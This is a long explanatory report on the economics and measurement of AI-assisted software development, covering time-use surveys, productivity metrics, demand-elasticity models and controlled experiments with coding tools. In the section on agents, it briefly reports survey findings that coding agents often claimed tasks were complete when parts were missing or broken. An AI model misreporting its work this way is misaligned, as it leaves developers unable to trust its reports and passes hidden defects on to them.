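# How Automation Affects Software Engineering Work: Productivity, Headcount and Codebase Quality

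## How software is built, measured and automated

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Programmers have automated parts of their own job since the 1950s. Since 2022 they have also had tools built on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and can write both. Employers want to know how much more software a developer produces with these tools, and whether firms then need fewer developers or more. Studies disagree on both questions, often because they measure different stages of software development.

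### From request to release

Suppose users of a calendar app complain that meetings show the wrong hour after the clocks change. Someone records the complaint as an issue, an entry in the team's shared list of bugs and tasks, and the team discusses what the app should do. A developer takes the issue and searches the codebase (all the product's source code, tests and configuration) for the code that needs to change. If the calendar is legacy code (old code still in use that is hard to change, often because it lacks tests or documentation), finding that code may take longer than fixing it.

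She works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where her edits don't affect her colleagues' work. She corrects the date calculation, adds a test that would have caught the bug, and saves the result as a commit, a set of code changes that has a short description and that anyone can later undo. She opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase. A colleague reviews it, points out that some countries change their clocks on other dates, and approves her revised version. The change joins the codebase, and some days later the team packages it with other changes into a release, a version of the software that users can install.

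*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats software development as a hierarchy of six layers, each built from the one before: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Every layer above the first needs a different kind of effort, such as checking, coordinating or deciding what to build. A tool that speeds up only the typing sends more material to people who are no faster than before, so the slowest stage limits total output however fast the others become.

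### Where the week goes

Writing new code is a small part of a developer's job. In June and July 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the last five workdays (*Time Warp*, 2025). Meetings and communication took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing pull requests 5%. The rest went to smaller activities, including security and compliance work, support tickets and documentation. In their ideal week, the developers would spend 20% of their time coding. Only 8% of the invited developers completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push at the time, so the exact shares are not very reliable.

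*The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) gives 14% for writing code, 13% for meetings, 11% each for debugging and for security and compliance, and 6% for code review. The number of respondents and the categories match the Microsoft survey, so this looks like the same data averaged differently, not a second measurement.

Estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding depend mostly on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several time-use studies: those with a detailed list of activities put coding at 11–16% of the week, while one that also counted debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) found more than 60%. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers described a typical week as 29% writing code, 17% meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running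 tests. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures its engineering teams, puts new code at about 15%, or 25–30% when testing and debugging are included.

Fifteen percent of a 40-hour week is six hours, so a tool that halved the time spent writing new code would save three hours. Current tools also help with debugging and testing, so they can save time on a larger share of the work. The big surveys date from 2024 and 2025, before coding agents became common, and the mix of tasks has probably shifted since. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which they did not report saving time.

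The split between new features and upkeep (fixing, adapting and understanding existing code) is harder to estimate. Debugging, security and compliance, and customer support take up 29% of the week in the figures from Choudhuri and colleagues, about twice the share for writing code, though some of that debugging is part of building new things. Vendors publish much higher numbers. BSSw's *Survey engineers want to code but spend all day on tech debt* summarises an August 2025 poll by Chainguard, a company that sells maintained software components, in which engineers put 16% of their week into writing code and building features and 84% into maintenance, upgrades and similar work. Since the two add up to exactly 100%, the 84% presumably includes meetings as well. A safer guess for upkeep is a quarter to a third of the week. Some of that time goes on technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make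 every later change take more work. An older survey, which *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses for its simulations, found that technical debt takes up 23% of developers' time on average.

### What counts as output

Firms and researchers mostly measure software work by counting what version-control systems already record. Lines of code are the oldest measure and the worst. A developer who replaces 300 tangled lines with 40 clear ones has improved the product but scores minus 260. Generated lines also take almost no effort to write, which breaks any link between length and effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that interactive AI agents raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

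How often developers commit depends on habit, from every ten minutes to once a day, and some AI agents now make commits themselves. Timestamps are also an unreliable measure of working hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used them to see whether developers at one company worked longer after they adopted AI. Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, but every additional commit, pull request or review leaves a timestamp, so busier records overstate the change in hours.

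Pull requests are a better unit, because a colleague has normally reviewed a change before it is merged. Their size still varies enormously, and developers can raise the count by splitting one change into several. Houck and colleagues note that in the first two months of compulsory remote work at Microsoft in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% while 78% of developers reported burnout. They also describe a team that deliberately gamed a target for how soon new hires open their first pull request by giving them trivial changes to make. Over the following year, those hires opened 23% more pull requests than a control group, apparently because the exercise forced them to set up their tools and learn the team's conventions. However, the evidence of benefit is itself a count of pull requests, so it has the same limitations.

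Task time suits experiments because researchers can give two groups the same job and compare how long each takes. But it leaves out the time spent by the reviewer and by whoever repairs the code six months later, and tasks that fit into an experiment tend to be small and self-contained. Asking people how many hours they saved has a related gap. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) notes that its survey question covered only time that a respondent's own tool had saved or cost, and missed the hours spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. The title refers to a newer candidate measure, the amount a developer spends on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Houck and colleagues class token use as a measure of activity, not of value delivered.

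Releases are the measure closest to what users receive, but a release may contain a one-line fix or a year's work. Internal business software is a large part of what developers make, and it hardly appears in public records. A release may also have no users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in the big app marketplaces has risen since mid-2025, but total use has not.

Researchers have not settled on any of these. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, all from 2023 or later, and found 187 markers, their word for anything a study uses to stand for productivity or a related outcome. The review had two phases, one for studies that explicitly examine productivity and one for studies of neighbouring outcomes such as satisfaction, and the median paper in each phase used five markers.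 Studies measured even task completion time in different ways, including stopwatch seconds, percentages and agreement with a statement on a scale, so when two studies agree on the direction of an effect, their results often can't be used to compare its size.

Wittig and colleagues also coded 167 results from the 27 explicit productivity studies by direction. About 63% were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative. The positive share was 71% among results based on developers' perceptions and 55% among objective measurements. Some of the gap comes from the questionnaires, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse. The counts give large and tiny effects equal weight, and several results often come from one paper, but the gap is still a reason to check how a study measured its gain before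 considering the gain's size.

### How to score a codebase

None of these counts measures how much work the next change will take. That depends on codebase quality, meaning how easily a developer can understand the code and change it without breaking it. Three kinds of score are meant to measure this quality.

A static-analysis tool reads source code without running it and reports each violation of its rules, such as an unused variable or an error that the program silently ignores. Researchers count these violations, often per thousand lines of code. The count depends on which rules the team has turned on, and in an unweighted count a cosmetic problem counts as much as a security flaw.

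Cognitive complexity, a measure from the code-analysis company Sonar, scores how hard it is to follow a function (a named block of code that does one job). The score starts at zero and rises by one at each break in the code's top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop, an "if" or an "else". A loop or an "if" nested inside another adds one more point for each level of nesting. By default, Sonar's tools flag functions that score above 15.

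CodeHealth, a commercial metric from the company CodeScene, rates whole files from 1 to 10. According to Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, the score combines the number and severity of code smells, patterns that tend to signal poor design. The software checks for 25 of them in Python. Files at 9 or above are Healthy, files from 4 up to 9 are in the Warning band, and files below 4 are Alert. In earlier studies by the same group, CodeHealth matched human judgements of maintainability better than the average human expert did, and its scores correlated with defects and development time. Two of the paper's authors work for CodeScene.

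For example, a function that calculates the delivery charge for an order might loop over the items, checking whether each is in stock and, if so, whether the customer is a member. It then checks whether the item weighs more than 20 kilograms, with one copy of this check for members and another for everyone else. The four possible prices are written as bare numbers inside four levels of nesting. The function is perhaps fifteen lines long and works correctly. Its cognitive complexity is 17: one point for the loop, two for the stock check, three for the membership check, four for each of the two weight checks, and one for each of the three "else" branches. CodeScene's tool would probably flag it too, because it has several blocks of nested logic. This code smell, called Bumpy Road Ahead, was the most common in the Python files that Borg and colleagues studied.

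To improve it, a developer moves the four prices into a small table, with rows for members and non-members and columns for light and heavy items. A one-line helper function looks up the price of an item. The main function now only loops over the order and adds the price of each item in stock. Every customer pays the same as before, and the score falls to 3. If the firm adds a third kind of customer, a developer can add a row to the table instead of writing another nested branch that might break the other two. The score does not measure whether the prices are right.

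### From compilers to agents

The compiler, which translates human-readable code into machine instructions, was programmers' first major labour-saving tool. IBM's Fortran compiler of 1957 spared them from writing most of those instructions by hand. Libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, later let developers add a payment form or a sorting routine without writing one. Automated tests took over the rechecking that people had done by clicking through screens after each change. The profession kept growing even though each of these tools removed work that had once filled much of a programmer's day.

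AI coding tools have come in three generations so far. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Chatbots that explain and draft code followed within months. Interactive coding agents arrived in early 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and completes a task over many steps. With an interactive agent, such as Claude Code running on her own computer, a developer describes the task, watches the work and approves the changes. Autonomous agents work without this supervision. GitHub launched one on 19 May 2025, and a developer can assign it an issue as she would to a colleague. The agent starts up a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and sends back a draft pull request. For the calendar bug, autocomplete would have sped up the typing, while an autonomous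 agent could do everything between the issue and the review. Demirer and colleagues note that the line between the two kinds of agent is blurry, because tools like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work interactively or autonomously.

By the middle of 2026, agents were writing about half of new code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July about their previous month's work. On average, they estimated that 47% of their code came entirely from agents, 38% from themselves with AI help and 27% from themselves alone. (The shares exceed 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) About 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents, while those who work mainly in C or C++ still wrote 38% by hand. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which uses data from more than 500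 companies on DX's measurement platform, reports that AI wrote 52.7% of code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% in the last quarter of 2025.

These agents still need supervision. Among the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 41% often had agents report a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken, and the same share complained of over-engineered solutions. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was the part of working with agents that the most developers (59%) found very or extremely demanding.

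## Economic theory: when faster programming means more or fewer programmers

When a tool speeds up only coding, we can easily calculate how much faster a developer's whole job gets. It is harder to work out whether employers then need fewer developers, because customers may buy more software when it gets cheaper, and someone has to maintain every new piece of software.

### How much faster the whole job gets

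Take an illustrative project of 100 hours, of which coding is 30. An AI tool makes the coding three times faster, so it now takes 10 hours. The other 70 hours stay as they were, the project takes 80 hours, and the team is 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a share P of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − P) + P/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains when part of a program must run in sequence.

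The share P usually matters more than the speed s. If the tool made coding instantaneous, the illustrative project would still take 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43 times. If coding is only 15% of the work, which is closer to what the big time-use surveys found, instant coding makes the whole job 1.18 times faster. A tool that also helped with debugging and testing, and made half of the work 1.5 times faster, would do slightly better, at 1.2 times.

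In a June 2026 blog post about the study by Demirer and colleagues, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas used the formula to estimate P, treating the rise in commits as the speed-up of the task and the rise in releases as the speed-up of the whole. He got about 35% for autocomplete, 32% for interactive agents and 36% for all tools. The match between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 36% compares commits that include the work of autonomous agents with a release figure that leaves those agents out. If P stays at 35%, a tool that speeds up only that share of the work can raise releases by at most 53%, however much it increases commits.

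The formula can also be too optimistic because it leaves out any work that the tool creates. If reviewing the AI's code adds 10 hours to the illustrative project, the total is 90 hours and the gain drops from 1.25 to 1.11.

### From speed to headcount

A team that is 1.25 times as fast can deliver the same software with 20% fewer developers, or more software with the same number. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives the standard argument using cloth, assuming that labour is the only cost and that competition pushes the price down to that cost. If each worker produces A units and earns a wage w, the price is p = w/A. Customers buy D(p) units, so the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. A rise in A reduces the labour needed for each unit, but it also lowers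 the price, which raises sales.

If the elasticity e is the same at every price, a productivity gain by a factor g multiplies headcount by g^(e−1). For the illustrative gain of 1.25, the price falls by 20%, with these results:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in software sold | Change in developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | none |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

A larger productivity gain changes headcount more, but in the same direction. If productivity tripled, headcount would fall by 42% at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 73% at 1.5. Faster progress in AI therefore does not by itself mean more job losses, as Bessen argues in response to forecasts of mass unemployment based on the pace of change.

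Several of the formula's assumptions fit software badly. Developers' pay is only part of a software company's costs, which also include sales staff, servers and now AI subscriptions. If developers' pay is half of the price and nothing else gets cheaper, the productivity gain of 1.25 lowers the price by 10% instead of 20%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 17%, and the firm needs 6% fewer developers. Headcount would grow only if the elasticity were above roughly 2.1. The numbers are the same if labour is the whole cost but the firm keeps half of the saving as profit.

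Every yard of cloth also takes labour, whereas an extra copy of an app costs almost nothing. And firms build a lot of software for their own use, which never has a price. For in-house software, it seems reasonable to treat the elasticity as the number of extra projects that become worth doing when each takes fewer hours, but that is very hard to observe.

A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because it can take customers from rivals. Early adopters might therefore add programmers while the industry employs fewer. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) raises this as a caveat to its estimate of GitHub Copilot's effect at firms that adopted it because of the timing of a contract review. The paper estimates that Copilot cut technical hiring at these firms by 29% but did not change total technical headcount.

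The formula fails if AI can do whole jobs. Bessen's model is about technology that makes workers more productive, and he notes that once machines replace people completely, demand for the product creates no demand for workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market between these two cases, where AI workers can fill new positions as well as existing ones. In the simulation, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts job growth, but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. Firms put AI into new positions when they can expand quickly, and replace existing workers with it when they can't. Reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost at the lowest elasticity, and layoffs for the rest.

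### What unlimited code is worth

Amdahl's law treats coding and the rest of the job as separate blocks of time, but extra code can make up for a little missing human effort. A developer might ask an agent for five versions of a change and pick the one that is easiest to check. Economists measure how easily code can replace human effort with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is near zero, a team has to combine the two in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. When σ is above one, plenty of code can largely replace human effort.

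Demirer and colleagues apply this to each of their six layers of software production. AI can make the people at a layer faster, or it can produce the output itself for them to review. In the second case, unreviewed output counts for nothing, and better AI means that an hour of review covers more of it. If the output of the layer below grows by a factor A and human effort stays fixed, the layer's own output grows by a factor of

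[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is the weight of the material from below, so a 1% increase in that material raises the layer's output by θ per cent. The economists fitted σ to how autocomplete's effects shrank between lines of code and releases, and got about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

With equal weights (θ = 0.5, an illustrative choice), twice as much code raises output by 21% and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Further increases add almost nothing. As A grows without limit, A^−3 goes to zero and output approaches (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)), or 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26 times its original level.

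This ceiling exists only if σ is below one. If σ is exactly one, economists call the production function Cobb–Douglas, and output has no upper limit. In the same example, doubling the code would then raise output by 41%, and ten times as much code would raise it by 216%. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI affects freely shared software, uses a Cobb–Douglas function to combine existing software packages with developers' labour. These inputs differ from AI code and human review, so both models can be right, but a modeller's choice of σ determines much of the answer.

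The fitted weight is about 0.75, higher than in the example. Applied layer by layer with that weight, the formula implies that unlimited lines of code would raise files by only 59%, commits by 32%, pull requests by 20%, projects by 14% and releases by 9%. The interactive agents in the study raised releases by 20%, above the 9% ceiling, presumably because they help with commits and pull requests as well as writing code. Demirer and colleagues call their function highly stylised and treat the fitted values as suggestive.

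This result depends heavily on the assumption that human effort is fixed. In the equal-weights example, a team would normally spend half its time writing and half checking. If AI did all the writing and the writers became reviewers, output would rise to 2.5 times its old level instead of 1.26 times. Demirer and colleagues leave this shift out because the full problem has no neat solution, but they accept that real developers will reallocate their effort. The 26% is therefore a fair estimate of the gain when a team gets a new tool and changes nothing else.

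### Weak links

The idea that one slow or faulty step limits everything else is older than AI. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled production as a series of tasks that must all go right. He named it the O-ring theory after the rubber seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product depends on ten tasks and each goes right 99% of the time, the product works about 90% of the time. If one of the ten drops to 50%, the product works 46% of the time, however good the other nine are. (The percentages are illustrative.)

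The same logic can raise the value of the people who do the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that when AI takes over some tasks, workers concentrate on the bottlenecks that are left, and each hour there is worth more because the other tasks are done better. Workers' income can therefore rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb also argue that when tasks depend on each other, indices of AI exposure, which add up the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, exaggerate how many workers AI will displace.

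*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the argument to whole economies. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and in its model total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. Jones and Tonetti chose such a low number for two main reasons. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, which they argue are an upper bound. The share of income paid for computers in the US private business sector has also fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, firms would be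 spending a growing share on them. As code gets cheaper, its share of spending may fall too, with firms spending more of the total on deciding what to build and checking that it works.

This argument is a better reason to expect human work to stay important than to expect the number of jobs to stay the same. If customers want no more software than before, a firm with instant coding still needs 30% fewer hours for the example 100-hour project.

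The main objection is that the weak links won't stay weak. Demirer and colleagues themselves find that the bottleneck moves closer to the release with each generation of tools. In the preliminary March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once machines can do the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) projects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about growth comes from how seriously they take bottlenecks. Someone can accept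 an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect very fast change if they also expect AI to take over the remaining tasks soon.

Teams can also eliminate a task without automating it. Human review is slow partly because companies require it for nearly every change, and a company could decide that low-risk changes need only automated tests. Economic models with a fixed list of essential tasks leave out that option.

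### Upkeep as a source of jobs

Every feature that a team ships becomes code that it has to keep working. An illustrative team has 1,000 units of code, and six developers keep it running. Another four write new features, adding 100 units a year. If upkeep grows in proportion to the codebase, the team's needs after five years look like this:

| Scenario | Units of code | Upkeep | Writing | Total developers |
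|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,500 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| AI halves the cost of writing, same output | 1,500 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| AI halves the cost of writing, output doubles | 2,000 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Output doubles and upkeep cost halves | 2,000 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The team of 16 has three more people than it would have had without AI, even though each writer is twice as productive. The extra three all work on upkeep. If AI also cut the labor needed for upkeep by 25%, the team would need 13 developers, the same as without AI. A 50% cut would bring it back to its original 10. A manager forecasting how many developers the firm will need in five years should therefore consider how AI affects the work of changing old code at least as much as how fast it writes new code.

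If the firm does not hire, maintenance gradually takes up all of the developers' time and the codebase stops growing. With ten developers, this happens at about 1,667 units. Writing code faster gets the team to that limit sooner but does not raise it. Halving the maintenance work per unit doubles the limit.

Six out of ten developers on upkeep is high compared with time-use surveys, which suggest that upkeep takes a quarter to a third of the week. With three on upkeep and seven writing new code, the first three totals become 11.5, 8 and 13. Their order is the same, but a firm that wants no extra output can cut more developers. The assumption that upkeep grows in line with size is also crude. Some old code runs for years without changes, teams can delete code they no longer need, and a tangled unit of code takes more work to maintain than a clean one.

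### Tasks that go and tasks that arrive

In the upkeep example, the kinds of work stay the same. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) considers what happens when they change. In its framework, people do some of the tasks in production and machines do the rest, and automation shifts tasks from people to machines. This has a displacement effect, in which labour loses work and receives a smaller share of income. It also has a productivity effect, in which production becomes cheaper, the industry expands, and it needs more people for the tasks machines can't do. New tasks in which people have the advantage bring labour back in, which the paper calls the reinstatement effect. Programming is one of its examples, because computers took over clerical work and created jobs in software development and database design.

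The productivity effect may not outweigh the displacement effect. The risk is greatest with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Suppose AI takes over 20 hours of the 100-hour project, and labour was the only cost. If the AI is free, the price falls by 20%, and a demand elasticity of one keeps the number of developers steady. If the AI costs nine-tenths of what it saves in labour, the price falls by only 2%, and the elasticity would have to be about 11 to keep the same number of developers. By this reasoning, cheap and excellent coding agents threaten jobs less than expensive mediocre ones, as long as agents leave people with some of the work.

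Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two nearly cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35%. They don't observe tasks directly but infer both effects from changes in labour's share of industry income that wages and the cost of capital can't explain. Anything else that changed this share, such as growing market power, would therefore be counted in the estimates. Still, the history shows that new tasks don't automatically arrive fast enough to replace the old ones.

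The framework treats each task as a separate unit that a firm can hand to a machine or keep. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses how AI is used. For example, AI might fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report for a data scientist, who checks only the draft. Because the whole chain then needs only one check, a firm may give the AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid adding another check.

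This also makes gains arrive in jumps. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that three steps each take an hour by hand, checking the result of the whole chain takes half an hour, and the worker reruns the chain until it succeeds. If the AI gets each step right half the time, the chain succeeds one time in eight and takes four hours on average, an hour longer than doing the work by hand. At 90% per step, it takes about 41 minutes. A coding agent that does everything between the issue and the review is this kind of chain, which may partly explain why developers handed over so much code within a year or so.

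Demirer, Horton and colleagues found in data on actual AI use that AI does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered among steps that are not. Two jobs with the same total exposure to AI can therefore have quite different prospects.

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on workers also depends on whether automation removes the expert parts of a job or the simple ones. If AI writes the routine code and leaves the design of large systems, the remaining job requires more skill, and pay can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the hard parts, more people are able to do what is left, so employment can rise while pay falls. A change in the number of programmers therefore doesn't show whether their pay has risen or fallen.

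### Will people want more software?

The case for more programmers depends on a demand elasticity above one, which has good historical precedent. Output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry hired more workers. Economists often call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

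*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) estimates that real US software output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers also rose. If falling prices caused all of that growth, the implied price elasticity of demand would be about 1.5. That is almost certainly too high, because businesses would have bought more software anyway as they grew and moved more of their work online. The figures also depend on a software price index, which is hard to construct because the product keeps changing.

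Even if demand is elastic now, it may not stay that way. Bessen's earlier study gives rough estimates for three industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that customers value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, people buy one set of clothes, and a price cut leads them to buy cloth for many other uses, such as a second set or curtains. Once they have enough, another price cut sells very little more. Employment therefore rises for decades and then falls, even though the technology keeps improving in much the same way. US mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen thinks software employment could also fall if people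 stop wanting new or better products, or if AI can make software without human labour, though he doesn't expect either in the near future.

Fortune (2026) makes a related objection, that the Jevons argument works only where there is a lot of unmet demand. Cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the wider accounting industry grew. Within software, the number of people with the job title "computer programmer" has similarly been falling for decades, while the number of software developers has risen.

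The evidence on unmet demand for software is mixed. Most firms have a backlog of software they want to build, which suggests that demand is highly elastic. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps stayed flat, which suggests less elastic demand, at least for consumer software, because people have limited time for apps and price rarely stopped them from using more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) recommends measuring continued use and maintenance as well as counting new projects. These measures are also a better guide to jobs, because a program that people still use after five years needs someone, or something, to maintain it.

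## Laboratory experiments on fixed programming tasks

The formulas above require an estimate of how much faster AI makes the coding itself, and a fixed-task experiment is the cleanest way to get one. Researchers give every participant the same assignment, randomly choose who may use AI, and compare how long the two groups take. If developers chose for themselves, the AI group might be younger, keener on new tools or worse at the programming language, and any of these differences could change the result. Random assignment tends to balance such differences between the groups, and does so more reliably as the groups grow.

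Some researchers use a crossover instead, in which every developer works both with and without AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a crossover in which people who program robots did each type of task once with an agent and once without. This design removes much of the effect of some developers being faster than others, though the researchers warn that their group was too small to generalise from statistically.

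### A toy web server in 2022

The best-known experiment tested GitHub Copilot as an autocomplete tool, just before its general release. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers through Upwork between 15 May and 20 June 2022 to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read the text of a request for a web page and return the right reply, without using a real network. The researchers timed each developer from receiving a copy of the project until a version passed all twelve automated tests, which every participant could see.

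Developers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average to finish the task, and those without it took 161. The widely quoted "55.8% faster" refers to the reduction in time, so developers with Copilot worked at about 2.3 times the speed. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%. If coding is 15% of a developer's job, the same reduction across all coding would make the whole job only about 9% faster.

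The averages cover the 35 people in each group who finished, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. Participants earned more for finishing faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. They had no reason to polish the code, and the researchers did not measure its quality. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Less experienced developers appeared to gain more, but the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.063, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none).

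### A harder task at Google

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey et al., 2024) tested 96 full-time Google engineers in June and July 2024 on a task closer to their normal work. The engineers started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to turn it into a service that logged messages from a fictional product. They had to search Google's codebase, edit unfamiliar C++ code, write new code and update the tests. Half of them used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that edits code in response to a written request. The other half switched these features off.

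Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it, a saving of 16%. The researchers analysed the logarithm of the time, which compares proportions and gives the slowest engineers less weight. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and how much each engineer already used AI, they estimated a saving of 21%. The confidence interval runs from a 40% saving to a 3% increase in time, and the p-value is 0.086, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Without the adjustments, the p-value is 0.038. A saving of about a fifth is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the evidence for it is weak.

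The interval is wide because engineers' recorded times varied so much, from 4 minutes to 271. With that much variation, a trial needs roughly 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 21% time saving, and Google's had 48.

Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is lower than the Copilot one mainly because they recruited only Google staff, while the Copilot experiment's Upwork freelancers vary more in skill. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the two intervals overlap between 21% and 40%. In the Google data, senior engineers appeared to gain more than junior ones, the opposite of the Copilot result, but that difference could easily be noise (p = 0.71). An employer can't determine from these two experiments which developers benefit most.

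### Handing the code to someone else

Neither experiment measured how the code affects the next developer who has to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a two-phase experiment run from October 2024 to January 2025. The 151 people who finished were nearly all professional developers. They worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, deliberately written with room for improvement. In phase 1, developers extended its search function to account for time. In phase 2, new developers extended those solutions to account for cost.

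In phase 1, the researchers assigned AI to people who already liked working with it rather than at random, partly because people told to give up their usual tools may use them anyway. The most common tools were Copilot, ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor. The 39 solutions written with AI took a median of 30.7% less time than the 37 written without it. The researchers' estimates of the time saved by habitual AI users range from 56% to 60%. Those estimates are in the range of earlier experiments, including one at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants, which Borg and colleagues cite for a 42% saving on Python exercises. But people who like AI may differ from people who don't in ways that the researchers could not adjust for, so phase 1 is weaker evidence than the Google trial.

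Phase 2 was properly randomized. Each of 75 new developers received a solution written with or without AI and had to extend it without using AI. Those who got AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for the others, but this 21% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes quicker to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The quality of the finished code was nearly the same. On the ten-point CodeHealth scale, which the researchers had made stricter for small programs, code that began with AI averaged 8.49 and the rest averaged 8.44. Tests covered about 70% of the lines in both groups.

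Developers who extended AI-assisted code were more likely to make an already complicated function worse (55% against 31%), but also more likely to fix one (20% against 9%). After phase 2, code first developed by a habitual AI user scored about 0.10 points higher on CodeHealth. Code first developed by an advanced Java developer instead of a beginner scored 0.16 higher, so the first developer's skill mattered more than the tool. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

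The experiment was too small to show that AI-assisted code is just as easy to extend. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in phase 2, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Nearly half of all participants spread the work over several sittings, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the developers' own estimates. The instructions did not specify how good the code had to be. One phase 2 developer spent 13 hours on the task, while another estimated that the code changes themselves took less than five minutes.

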